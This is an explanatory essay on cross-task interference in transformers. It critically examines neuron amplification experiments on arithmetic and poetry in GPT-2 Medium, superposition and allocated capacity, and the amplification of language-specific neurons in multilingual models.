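# Cross-task interference inside language models

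## How tasks share a transformer

Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) found in *Selective Neuron Amplification* that amplifying a few neurons that respond to arithmetic in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019, made its poetry less fluent. Amplifying its poetry neurons hardly changed its arithmetic.

This is an example of cross-task interference, in which strengthening a model for one task lowers its performance on another. The obvious explanation, which Akhtar and colleagues give, is that tasks compete for the model's limited capacity. It's less obvious that limited capacity would cause damage in only one direction. To find out whether it could, we need to know what the tasks share.

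### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a long list of numbers (a vector) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens. For example, a head at the word "it" might copy information from the noun that "it" refers to. Each layer also contains a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. The MLP is made of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the token's vector and adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the block's output. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each, or about 98,000 neurons in all. Heads, MLP blocks and individual neurons are all components of the model. A forward pass is one run through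 all the layers, ending in a probability for every possible next token.

Most current work on the insides of transformers follows the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer reads the vector it receives, computes something, and adds the result to that vector rather than replacing it. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, whatever a component adds stays there for every later layer unless one of them cancels it, so a component can affect another many layers later.

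Within a single forward pass, each layer can influence only the layers after it. Neurons at layer 8 change the input to layer 21, but layer 21 can affect layer 8 only in later passes, by changing which token the model produces and adds to its input. One component can therefore disturb another that cannot disturb it in the same pass, even in a model with unlimited capacity.

The stream has limited room, though. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions (the numbers in its vector). GPT-2 Medium, for example, has 4,096 neurons per block and 1,024 dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one, and about as many have yet to read from it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do little except clear out what earlier layers wrote.

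Tasks don't necessarily interfere just because many of them share the stream. A single head works with only 64 or 128 dimensions at a time, and two heads can write to completely separate parts of the stream. Normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size before each layer reads it, does connect all the parts, because a large addition in one direction makes the rest relatively smaller. But every pair of tasks shares the stream and its normalisation, so this sharing can't explain which pairs interfere or in which direction the interference runs.

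### Finding a circuit

More specifically, tasks can share components. A task's circuit is the set of components that cause the model's behaviour on that task. The most direct evidence for a circuit comes from ablation, which means switching the components off, usually by setting their outputs to zero, and measuring how far performance falls.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, estimate how important each component of a model is to its answer. They pair a prompt whose answer is known with a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer, such as an addition problem with one of the numbers changed. Activation patching would measure a component's importance by copying its output from the altered run into the original run and seeing how much the answer shifts. But this takes a separate forward pass for each component, and their models have up to 1,188 heads and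 MLP blocks and up to 350,208 neurons. So they estimate all the effects at once by attribution. The basic version multiplies the difference in a component's output between the two runs by the gradient, the rate at which the answer's score changes with that output.

They do this for 1,000 prompts per task. In their main setting they keep the top-scoring tenth of the components for each prompt, and the task's circuit is the set of components that appear in at least half of the 1,000 lists. Then they ablate the circuit and test the model on 200 fresh prompts. As a control, they also ablate a random set of the same size with the same mix of heads and blocks. Removing almost any components does some harm, so only the harm beyond what the random set causes is evidence that the task depends on the circuit in particular. The same concern applies to strengthening components. If poetry gets worse when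 someone strengthens arithmetic neurons, strengthening any neurons in that layer might have had the same effect.

The circuit found for a task also depends on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani ran two attribution methods on the same tasks and models. At the level of heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical sets of components and 0 means none in common.

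Ablation shows what a task depends on when the model runs normally, but not what happens when someone turns those components up. Amplification, steering and further training are ways to do that. During a forward pass, amplification multiplies the output of chosen components, and steering adds a fixed direction to the residual stream. Unlike further training, neither changes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), so the effect ends when the intervention does.

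Amplification, steering and training need not have the same side effects. Amplification multiplies a neuron's existing activation, so a neuron that is inactive while the model writes a poem stays inactive. If amplifying "arithmetic" neurons spoils a poem, those neurons were already contributing to it, despite their label. Steering changes the residual stream even when the prompt is unrelated to the target behaviour. Training can change components that nobody selected.

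### Effects with a direction

The directed effect of task B on task A is the change in A's score after strengthening the model for B. A negative effect is called interference. The relation between two tasks is asymmetric when the effect of B on A differs in size or sign from the effect of A on B.

Differences in size need careful interpretation. If strengthening arithmetic lowers the poetry score by ten points and strengthening poetry lowers the arithmetic score by two, arithmetic may really do more harm. But the first intervention may also have been stronger, the poetry score may be more sensitive, or the arithmetic score may already have been close to zero, with little left to lose. Differences in sign are more robust, since no choice of units turns a gain into a loss. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) trained models on mixtures of question types and found pairs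 whose effects on each other had opposite signs. Replacing an average question type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require the model to chain several facts, while replacing one with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions.

Many explanations of interference rely on how similar two tasks are inside the model. One common measure is circuit overlap, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Another is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. Both measures are symmetric, meaning they give the same value whichever task comes first. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that a symmetric measure must make the same prediction for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A, so it cannot get both right when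 they have opposite signs. The same problem arises when the effects differ in size. If the true effects are −10 and 0 points, the best symmetric prediction is −5 for both, which is off by five points each time.

Overlap could still be part of the explanation. Perhaps it determines how strongly two tasks interact, while some difference between them determines which one performs worse. If so, the explanation has to include that difference as well as the shared components.

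### Superposition and allocated capacity

Competition for room can supply a property of this kind. The argument starts from features, which are properties of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the model represents as directions in the space of its activations (the numbers flowing through it). The further the activation vector extends in a feature's direction, the more of that property is present.

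A space with 1,024 dimensions has room for exactly 1,024 directions at right angles to one another. If the directions only have to be nearly at right angles, many more fit, and the number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small trained networks use such directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap, a later layer that reads one feature also picks up a little of any active feature that overlaps with it.

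Sharing dimensions causes little interference when features are rarely active. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two features on a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down. When only one is active, the sign shows which. When both are active, they cancel out. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, they cancel on only one input in 400. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports a similar effect in a network with five features and two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent from 90% of inputs, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

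Arithmetic and poetry seldom appear in the same passage, so their features seem like good candidates for sharing space in a model. Sharing causes little interference when the features are rarely active together, but someone who pushes up arithmetic features while the model is writing a poem breaks that condition. Results from a network with five features are very far from establishing that this happens in GPT-2, though the explanation is appealing.

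Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, give a measure of how much room a feature has. Write φ_i for the vector of feature i: its direction is the feature's direction, and its length is the strength with which the model stores the feature. The allocated capacity of feature i is

C_i = (φ_i·φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i·φ_j)²

where the dot product φ_i·φ_j is the length of one vector times the length of the other times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a later layer reads feature i along the feature's own direction. The numerator is the square of what it receives from feature i. The denominator adds the squares of what it receives from every feature, including i. So C_i is the feature's own share of its readout. It equals 1 when the feature is at right angles to all the others, and by convention 0 when the model doesn't store the feature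 at all. Added up over all features, it can't exceed the number of dimensions, which is why Scherlis and colleagues describe it as a fraction of a dimension. Each of the two opposed features on one dimension has 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5.

For two features with strengths s₁ and s₂ and cosine 0.5, the formula reduces to C₁ = s₁² / (s₁² + 0.25 s₂²). The formula for C₂ is the same with s₁ and s₂ swapped. The values below illustrate the published formula and aren't measurements from any model.

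| Strengths (first, second) | Capacity of the first | Capacity of the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2, 1 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 3, 1 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 6, 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

At equal strength, each feature has a capacity of 0.8. Doubling the strength of either one raises its capacity to 0.94 and lowers the other's to 0.5. When the strengths start at 3 and 1, doubling the strong feature cuts the weak one's capacity by about two thirds, from 0.31 to 0.10, while doubling the weak feature cuts the strong one's only from 0.97 to 0.90. The cosine is 0.5 in every row, so the asymmetry comes from the difference in strength. Competition for capacity can therefore be asymmetric, and strong features should hurt weak ones more than the reverse.

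Part of this asymmetry arises because the strong feature starts with a much higher ratio of squared signal to squared interference in its readout. Doubling the rival divides that ratio by four for both features, from 36 to 9 for the strong one and from 0.44 to 0.11 for the weak one, but the strong feature's signal remains well above the interference. Whether the loss affects a task's score depends on how clean a signal the task needs, which the formula does not include.

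*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026), which builds a model of forgetting on the same formula, distinguishes a feature's capacity from its readout. Later layers learned to read the feature at a certain strength and in a certain direction. If either changes and those layers don't adapt, they get the wrong value, even if the feature still has a whole dimension to itself. Adjusting the later layers repairs this damage but can't restore lost capacity. So a fall in performance after strengthening a feature doesn't prove that capacity ran short. For example, doubling a feature that is at right angles to all the others leaves every C_i unchanged, but may still disrupt any layer that relied on the old value.

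A low C_i also doesn't show that a task will suffer. Shi and colleagues stress that C_i describes geometry and doesn't establish how well the model performs or whether it uses the feature. Computing it requires the vectors of all the features, which are known in a toy network because the experimenter put them there, but are usually unknown in a trained language model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) raises the same obstacle to measuring superposition from a network's weights. Neurons can't simply stand in for features, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. Still, neurons may be better units than their reputation suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which are auxiliary networks trained to extract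 features. But a sparse description doesn't provide a list of feature vectors with their strengths. Akhtar and colleagues infer from the damage to poetry that circuits in GPT-2 compete for shared capacity.

### Room in the activations and room in the weights

"Capacity" has many meanings in this literature; Shi and colleagues list seven. Allocated capacity describes room in the activations of a model as it stands, meaning how cleanly one layer's vector separates features. "Capacity" can also mean the model's limited number of parameters (its weights) and the amount of information they can hold, both of which tasks compete for during training.

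Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, give a clear example of the competition in training. They trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with made-up biographies. A model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up a quarter of the data or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. More training didn't help much. With biographies at 20%, the model still recalled hardly any after training on each one about 3,000 times. They explain this as a knapsack problem, in which a model's limited capacity goes wherever it reduces the overall error most. On this account, learning web text reduces the error more until the biographies are common enough.

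In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) derive a similar rule for individual features in a simplified network that learns many tasks at once. The rule ranks each feature by how often its task occurs multiplied by how much of that task's signal it carries, and a network with room for N features ends up with the top N. If a rare task's feature ranks below all the features learned for common tasks, the network may learn it briefly, but updates from the common tasks then overwrite it. Wider networks have room for more features, and updates from different tasks interfere less. This competition is also lopsided, because frequent tasks push out rare ones, but the outcome depends on a task's frequency in the training data rather than a feature's strength in the finished model.

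The way a task is strengthened determines which kind of capacity could run short. Amplification and steering don't change the weights, so tasks don't compete for parameters. If a capacity shortage explains the side effects of these methods, it must be in the activations. Further training can run into either limit, because changing the weights also changes the activations. A small model that loses one skill while learning another may have too few parameters for both, which would tell us very little about why amplifying neurons in a trained model makes its poetry worse.

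## Arithmetic and poetry neurons in GPT-2

Akhtar and colleagues mainly wanted to improve a model's performance on tasks it can only partly do, without training it further. They call their method Selective Neuron Amplification. The interference result comes from a short follow-up test of that method, so what it means depends on how they choose the neurons and score the tasks.

### How the method works

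They run the model on examples of the task, such as arithmetic problems, and on simple descriptive sentences that serve as a neutral reference. For every neuron in every layer, they subtract its average activation on the neutral text from its average activation on the task. They treat the neurons with the largest positive differences as the task's neurons, then amplify some of them in one chosen layer.

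If neuron i has activation a_i and writes the vector a_i w_i to the residual stream, then multiplying its output by m adds a further (m − 1) a_i w_i. At m = 2.5, for example, the addition is 1.5 times the neuron's usual vector. Because the addition scales with a_i, the same m can change the residual stream a lot on one prompt and hardly at all on another.

The 12 tasks are easy, medium and hard versions of arithmetic, poetry, code completion and logic. One arithmetic prompt is the sum 847 + 293, and one poetry prompt is a verse about moonlight for the model to complete. For each task, Akhtar and colleagues tried all 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium (numbered 0 to 23), seven neuron counts from 3 to 25, and 12 multipliers from 1.1 to 2.4. That makes 2,016 settings per task and 24,192 runs in all. The score is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, and the gain is the relative change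 in that probability.

The model's confidence before the intervention (its baseline probability) predicted the gain better than the type of task did. Across the 12 tasks, the Spearman rank correlation between baseline probability and gain was −0.762. All three arithmetic tasks and the medium and hard poetry tasks had baselines below 0.07, and these five gained 27.85% on average. The other seven had baselines above 0.10 and rarely gained more than 7%. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that a low baseline often means the model has the right circuit but the circuit contributes too weakly, while a high baseline means there is little left to amplify.

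Although there were 24,192 runs, the correlation rests on only 12 points, which limits the strength of this evidence. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation was −0.503, which isn't statistically significant (p = 0.095). Akhtar and colleagues also moved the boundary of the low-confidence group from 0.05 to 0.07 after seeing the results, because medium and hard poetry, at 0.066 and 0.063, behaved like the arithmetic tasks.

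Relative change also tends to be larger when the baseline is low. The same push on the model that raises a probability of 0.01 by 28% would raise a probability of 0.40 by only 15%. Code, with baselines between 0.32 and 0.51, gained 3.2% on average, so the choice of scale probably explains only part of the pattern.

It's also unclear how specific the chosen neurons are to their tasks. Akhtar and colleagues had this problem when they applied the method to SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that people labelled positive or negative. Comparing each kind of review with neutral text gave two sets of neurons that overlapped by 53%. To get separate sets, they had to compare positive reviews directly with negative ones. The arithmetic and poetry neurons come from the comparison with neutral text, so some of them may respond to anything that doesn't look like a plain descriptive sentence.

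In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) used a similar method to look for literary neurons in the same model. He compared its activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on GPT-4's imitations of it. Switching off 50 of the neurons that best distinguished the two, all at layer 21, raised a score for literary style from 0.793 to 0.997, but switching off one or five of them lowered it. The study is small and some of its numbers are inconsistent (the largest effect size is 1.4 in the text and 3.12 in a table), so the size of the improvement is not very reliable. Still, a neuron that is active while the model reads good prose doesn't necessarily help the model write it.

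### The interference test

Layer 8 gave the best average gains for arithmetic at all three levels of difficulty, and layer 21 did so for poetry. To test for interference, Akhtar and colleagues amplified 15 arithmetic neurons at layer 8 by a factor of 2.5, and poetry fluency fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. When they amplified poetry neurons at layer 21, arithmetic performance did not change meaningfully.

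The paper reports little else about the test. It defines four metrics, none of which is fluency. It doesn't give the number of poems or arithmetic problems, the neuron count or multiplier for the poetry amplification, or a figure for the change in arithmetic performance. It describes the layer 8 setting as consistently the best for arithmetic, but that setting's multiplier of 2.5 is outside its sweep, which stopped at 2.4.

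They also don't report a control with random neurons, so the fall in fluency might have nothing to do with arithmetic. Perhaps amplifying 15 neurons that respond to place names would reduce the poetry's fluency just as much.

Another passage in the same paper seems to contradict this result. Akhtar and colleagues say, as evidence that layer 8 specialises in arithmetic, that the same intervention has almost no effect on poetry or code. Perhaps they mean that amplifying poetry neurons at layer 8 doesn't improve poetry, which could be true even if amplifying arithmetic neurons there makes it worse. But if both passages describe the effect of arithmetic neurons on poetry, they can't both be right.

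### Whether the asymmetry is real

The correct token in the arithmetic tasks had a baseline probability between 0.3% and 2.6%, so arithmetic couldn't have fallen by 8 percentage points on that scale. This is a floor effect, where harm is hard to detect in a score that is already near its minimum.

Poetry started at higher probabilities than arithmetic, but if fluency means the probability of the expected token, medium and hard poetry still couldn't have fallen by 8 points, because they started at 6.6% and 6.3%. Easy poetry could have, since it started at 15.2%. Fluency may instead be a separate rating of the generated text, or the "percentage points" may be relative changes.

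Log-odds are a better scale for comparing the two tasks. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no lower limit. They are also closer to how the model computes its answer. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to one token's logit while the others stay the same adds exactly 1 to its log-odds, whatever its starting probability.

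Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They generally prefer to measure the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. The choice of metric can change a study's conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the GPT-2 family, probability and logit difference gave different estimates of how much a particular token position mattered. It also argues that measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer, which is a serious problem for a study of interference.

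The table below shows what a fall of 1 in log-odds would do to some of the baselines that Akhtar and colleagues report. The losses are calculated, not measured.

| Task | Baseline | After the fall | Loss in percentage points | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic, lowest baseline | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2 | 63% |
| Arithmetic, highest baseline | 2.6% | 1.0% | 1.6 | 63% |
| Poetry, hard | 6.3% | 2.4% | 3.9 | 62% |
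| Poetry, easy | 15.2% | 6.2% | 9.0 | 59% |
| Code, highest baseline | 51% | 28% | 23 | 46% |

Easy poetry loses 9 points, which is within the reported range of 8 to 12. Arithmetic loses at most 1.6 points, which someone could easily describe as no meaningful change. Akhtar and colleagues don't say which scale they used for losses. If they compared probabilities in percentage points, equal damage in both directions could have produced the asymmetry they report. If they measured relative change, as they do for gains, a 63% loss in arithmetic would have been hard to miss, so the asymmetry is more likely to be real.

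Scoring arithmetic by accuracy wouldn't have helped, because a token with a probability of 1% or 2% is rarely the model's top choice, so accuracy would have been close to zero from the start. Accuracy can also hide changes when the model is very confident. In the film review experiment, amplification left accuracy on the most confident reviews exactly the same in all 60 settings, and Akhtar and colleagues take this as proof that those circuits were saturated. But accuracy changes only when the model switches from one label to the other, so the model's confidence could have changed a lot without affecting accuracy.

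The two tasks may also have differed in length. The arithmetic score concerns a single token, whereas a poem has many, and each generated token becomes part of the input for the next. If fluency describes a whole generated poem, a small disturbance at layer 8 could have built up over many tokens, while the layer 21 disturbance was tested on only one.

### Layer order

Akhtar and colleagues' more detailed explanation for the asymmetry, if it is real, is the order of the layers. A change at layer 8 passes through the 15 layers after it, including layer 21, where they locate poetry. They argue that layer 8 has already finished the arithmetic by the time anything changes at layer 21.

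The claim about poetry is reasonable, since earlier layers can disrupt later ones. But the claim about arithmetic also depends on GPT-2 Medium finishing its arithmetic about a third of the way through the network.

Experiments on other models suggest that arithmetic finishes much later. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) applied activation patching to the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers. Among the MLP blocks at the last token of the question, those at layers 19 and 20 had the largest effect.

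To test whether the MLP blocks around layer 20 carry the result or the numbers in the question, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The blocks' effect dropped sharply on these pairs, as expected if they write the result. Attention was most important around layer 13, and its effect was much the same whether or not the two results matched, so it seems to bring the numbers to the last token for the MLP blocks to use.

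Later studies also found that the answer emerges late. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a simple classifier can read the sum from the activations by about layer 17 or 18, but the correct sum doesn't become the model's top prediction until somewhere between layers 23 and 31. *All for One* (2025) found that in several models, the meaningful computation in mental arithmetic happens very late in the network and only at the last token.

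The layer 8 neurons in GPT-2 Medium might promote numbers in general. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that on subtraction problems, a model with more than 40 layers starts to predict numbers at around layer 9, but approaches the correct result only in its middle and late layers. If the layer 8 neurons play a similar early role, amplifying them would make all numbers more likely, including the correct one, and Akhtar and colleagues' score would record this as better arithmetic. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probability can't distinguish a boost to the right answer from a boost to every answer of the same kind.

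This would also be a simple explanation for the damage to poetry. A strong signal to produce numbers in the middle of a verse will make the verse worse, whether or not the model's circuits lack capacity. This is only a guess about GPT-2 Medium, which is so bad at arithmetic that it may have nothing like the circuits in GPT-J.

Some of this evidence is compatible with the argument from layer order. Layer 20 of GPT-J's 28 layers corresponds to about layer 17 of GPT-2 Medium's 24, so if the two models are similar, GPT-2 Medium has done most of its arithmetic before layer 21. But the result still has to pass through the remaining layers and be converted into probabilities. Layer order doesn't guarantee that arithmetic is unaffected, because the poetry neurons at layer 21 add their output to the same stream as the result and can raise the logits of other tokens above it.

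Akhtar and colleagues' film review experiment shows that changes at layer 21 can override what earlier layers have computed. Amplifying ten neurons there by a factor of 12 raised accuracy on uncertain reviews from 34.8% to 93.9%. They used each review's correct label to choose which ten neurons to amplify, so the gain doesn't show that the model got better at judging reviews. At a factor of 2, closer to the strengths they used for arithmetic and poetry, accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points. The poetry amplification may therefore have been too weak to affect arithmetic.

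Amplifying the layer 21 neurons may also have done almost nothing on arithmetic prompts. Akhtar and colleagues describe these neurons as responding to the context of a full sentence, and a prompt like "47 + 83 =" has very little of that. If the neurons were nearly inactive, multiplying their outputs by 2.5 added nearly nothing. But any arithmetic neurons that respond to unusual text in general would have been active during a poem. The asymmetry would then come from a difference in how much each intervention changed the neurons' outputs. Akhtar and colleagues could have checked this by reporting how active each set of neurons was on the other task.

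### Competition for capacity

In their list of contributions, Akhtar and colleagues instead attribute the one-way damage to competition for capacity. Their only evidence for this competition is the damage itself, because they don't measure capacity or how much the two tasks' features overlap.

If features compete, strong ones should harm weak ones more than weak ones harm strong ones. Nobody has measured how strongly GPT-2 Medium represents arithmetic and poetry, but Akhtar and colleagues interpret a low baseline as a sign that a circuit contributes too weakly. By that standard, arithmetic is the weaker task, with baselines of 0.3% to 2.6% against 6.3% to 15.2% for poetry. Amplifying poetry neurons should therefore have hurt arithmetic more than amplifying arithmetic neurons hurt poetry, but they found the opposite.

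This is some evidence against the capacity explanation but doesn't refute it, because a model can represent arithmetic strongly at layer 8 and still get the sum wrong if later layers fail to compute it. The capacity explanation also depends on how strong the features are where they overlap, which the final probability doesn't measure.

The size of the damage is also hard to predict without knowing how much the features overlap. Suppose an arithmetic feature and a poetry feature are initially equally strong, and amplification makes the arithmetic feature 2.5 times as strong. If the cosine between them is 0.1, the allocated capacity of the poetry feature falls only from 0.99 to 0.94. If the cosine is 0.5, it falls from 0.80 to 0.39. Fifteen neurons out of 4,096 could therefore do a lot of harm, but only if they write in directions that poetry already uses heavily.

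Layer order would also matter if the two tasks compete for room in the stream. The extra arithmetic signal from layer 8 can interfere with poetry in all 15 later layers, while the extra poetry signal from layer 21 shares the stream with arithmetic for only two more layers and the output step. Competition for room and layer order could therefore produce the reported asymmetry together. But layer order would then explain the direction of the asymmetry, and the extra signal could cause the damage simply by disturbing later layers, even without a shortage of room.

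### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest missing experiment is to amplify random neurons from the same layer. They should add a vector of about the same size while the model writes poetry, because 15 inactive neurons would not be a useful control. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), a study of small sets of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse, uses thorough controls of this kind. It compares the chosen neurons with random neurons from the same type of weight matrix and with neurons that have unusually large weights. It also measures how many random neurons must be removed to do equal damage, which is nearly 10% of all neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

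If random neurons hurt poetry as much as the arithmetic neurons do, poetry's sensitivity to changes at layer 8 explains the result without any competition between the two tasks. If random neurons do half as much damage, the interpretation is less clear. One could subtract the random effect and attribute the rest to arithmetic. *Prune to Probe* (2026), which switches off neurons to test how stable a model's decisions are, is stricter. It discards any case in which random interventions have a substantial effect, even when the targeted one has a much larger effect, because the model is then fragile in general.

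Layer order is easy to test because depth and task can be varied separately. Akhtar and colleagues compared arithmetic neurons at layer 8 with poetry neurons at layer 21, so both depth and task differed. They could also amplify poetry neurons at layer 8 and arithmetic neurons at layer 21. If depth is responsible, poetry neurons at layer 8 should hurt arithmetic, and arithmetic neurons at layer 21 should do little harm to poetry. If arithmetic neurons hurt poetry from both layers and poetry neurons hurt arithmetic from neither, then something about the tasks is responsible.

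Pairs of tasks at similar depths would also test whether layer order explains the asymmetry. The best layers for arithmetic and logic were 8 and 10, and those for poetry and code were 21 and 22. If layer order is the explanation, there should be little asymmetry within either pair, and the early pair should harm the late pair more than the reverse. Akhtar and colleagues report two of the 12 directed effects among the four domains.

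All of these experiments need scores that are equally sensitive to harm in both tasks. For arithmetic, one could measure the difference between the logits of the correct sum and a few wrong numbers, which would also show whether amplification improves arithmetic or just makes numbers more likely. For poetry, one could compare the logits of the word a human poet wrote and a word that doesn't fit. Choosing arithmetic problems that the model already gets right fairly often would further reduce the floor effect. To make the two amplifications comparable, one could adjust their strengths until each produces the same gain in log-odds on its own task, and then compare the side effects.

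Testing a single multiplier isn't enough either. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed how a simplified transformer's predictions change as steering gets stronger, and checked the results on eleven language models. The probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and the strength at which it peaks depends on the token and prompt. Steering adds a fixed vector, while amplification adds one that varies with the neurons' activity, so their theorems don't directly apply to amplification. But if amplification behaves similarly, a test at 2.5 alone could measure one task before its peak and the other after it. Running both directions at every multiplier would show whether the asymmetry appears at all of them or only some.

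Repeating the experiment in a wider model would test capacity most directly. With more dimensions, the same features can lie closer to right angles, so interference from overlap should shrink, while the order of the layers stays the same. The larger GPT-2 models aren't suitable because they are deeper as well as wider. Two of the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data in the same order, make a better pair. The versions with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters both have 24 layers, but their residual streams have 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, respectively. The larger model will also be better at both tasks, so the comparison would still depend on matching the doses and scoring in log-odds.

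## Amplifying components for languages, question answering and mathematics

The GPT-2 experiment tested one pair of tasks in one small model. Languages allow a much broader test, because benchmarks include the same kinds of question in many of them. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, amplified the neurons for each of 18 languages in six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the effect on that language and on the others.

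### Language neurons

They chose the neurons with a method from *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024), which had shown that switching off a tiny share of a model's neurons can badly damage a single language. For each neuron, the method estimates p_k, the fraction of tokens in language k for which the neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing each p_k by the total over all languages gives shares q_k that add up to 1. The neuron's score is the entropy of these shares:

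H = −Σ_k q_k ln q_k

With 18 languages, H is 0 for a neuron active in only one of them and ln 18, or about 2.89, for a neuron equally active in all of them. Rahmanisa and colleagues kept neurons with the lowest 1% of scores, leaving out those that were rarely active in any language. The number kept ranged from 9 for English in Gemma 2 9B to 1,644 for Quechua in Gemma 2 2B.

In their main experiments, they set each of these neurons to a fixed value, its highest average activation on any sentence in its own language, instead of multiplying its activation. A Tamil neuron that would have been inactive on a Russian sentence is then as active as on the Tamil sentence that activates it most. Each neuron adds the same vector whatever the prompt, so this is closer to steering than to amplification as defined earlier.

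In a preliminary test on the smaller models, Rahmanisa and colleagues counted how often strengthening Tamil neurons on an English prompt made the Tamil answer more likely relative to the English one. Using fixed values did so for at least 97% of prompts in each of the three models. Adding each neuron's highest activation in the current sentence did so for 11% of prompts in Gemma 2 2B and none in the other two models. Like multiplication, this method has little effect if the neuron is inactive.

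### Effects on other languages

The clearest damage was on XWinograd, a test in six languages where the model must work out which of two things a pronoun refers to. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from strengthening the neurons of the question's language and from strengthening those of another language. The baselines are averages over the six languages. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of the model's accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing that was lost when another language's neurons were strengthened.

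| Model | Baseline | Same language | Other languages | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 63.3% | +0.17 | −3.38 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.1% | −0.03 | −7.19 | 27% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.8% | +0.15 | −3.38 | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.3% | +0.29 | −5.46 | 30% |
| SeaLLMs 1.5B | 72.8% | −0.76 | −6.83 | 30% |
| SeaLLMs 7B | 75.6% | +1.27 | −6.71 | 26% |

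Amplifying a language's own neurons barely improved performance in that language, while amplifying another language's neurons reduced it substantially. The loss was between 25% and 30% of above-chance accuracy in every model. Rahmanisa and colleagues say that the harm is greater in larger models, which is true of the Qwen and Gemma models in percentage points. However, a model that scores 77% on a two-choice test is 27 points above chance, while one that scores 63% is only 13 points above. If crowding in the residual stream caused the damage, one might expect less of it in the larger models, which have wider streams. These results show no sign of that, although the strength of the amplification also varied between models.

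On XCOPA, where models choose the more plausible of two causes or effects in 11 languages, amplifying other languages' neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 6.0 points. The Qwen models and the SeaLLMs, which share an architecture, lost 36% to 46% of their above-chance accuracy, while the Gemma models lost 19% to 25%. Model family therefore seems to matter more than size. On Include-lite, a set of exam questions with four options, amplifying other languages' neurons had a much smaller average effect, between −1.0 and +0.5 points.

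Results for individual language pairs appear only as heat maps, and floor effects make asymmetries between the languages hard to interpret. Before any intervention, Qwen2.5 7B scored 78% on XCOPA in Vietnamese and 49% in Quechua. Intervening on Quechua neurons could therefore lower the Vietnamese score a lot, but intervening on Vietnamese neurons could hardly lower the Quechua score, which was already near chance.

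### Pushing the model into the wrong language

Rahmanisa and colleagues chose these fixed values because they were the best at pushing the model's answers into the target language. Pushing a model towards Thai while it processes a Russian question should make it do worse on the question, so the damage can be explained without involving capacity.

Their translation experiments support this explanation. They scored translations from English with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. When the prompt asked Qwen2.5 0.5B to translate into "the target language" without naming it, the score for French was 0.5. Strengthening the French neurons raised it to 12.9. Naming French in the prompt gave 13.9 without any intervention, and doing both gave 14.0. Strengthening the neurons therefore seems to have affected which language the model used, without making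 it better at French.

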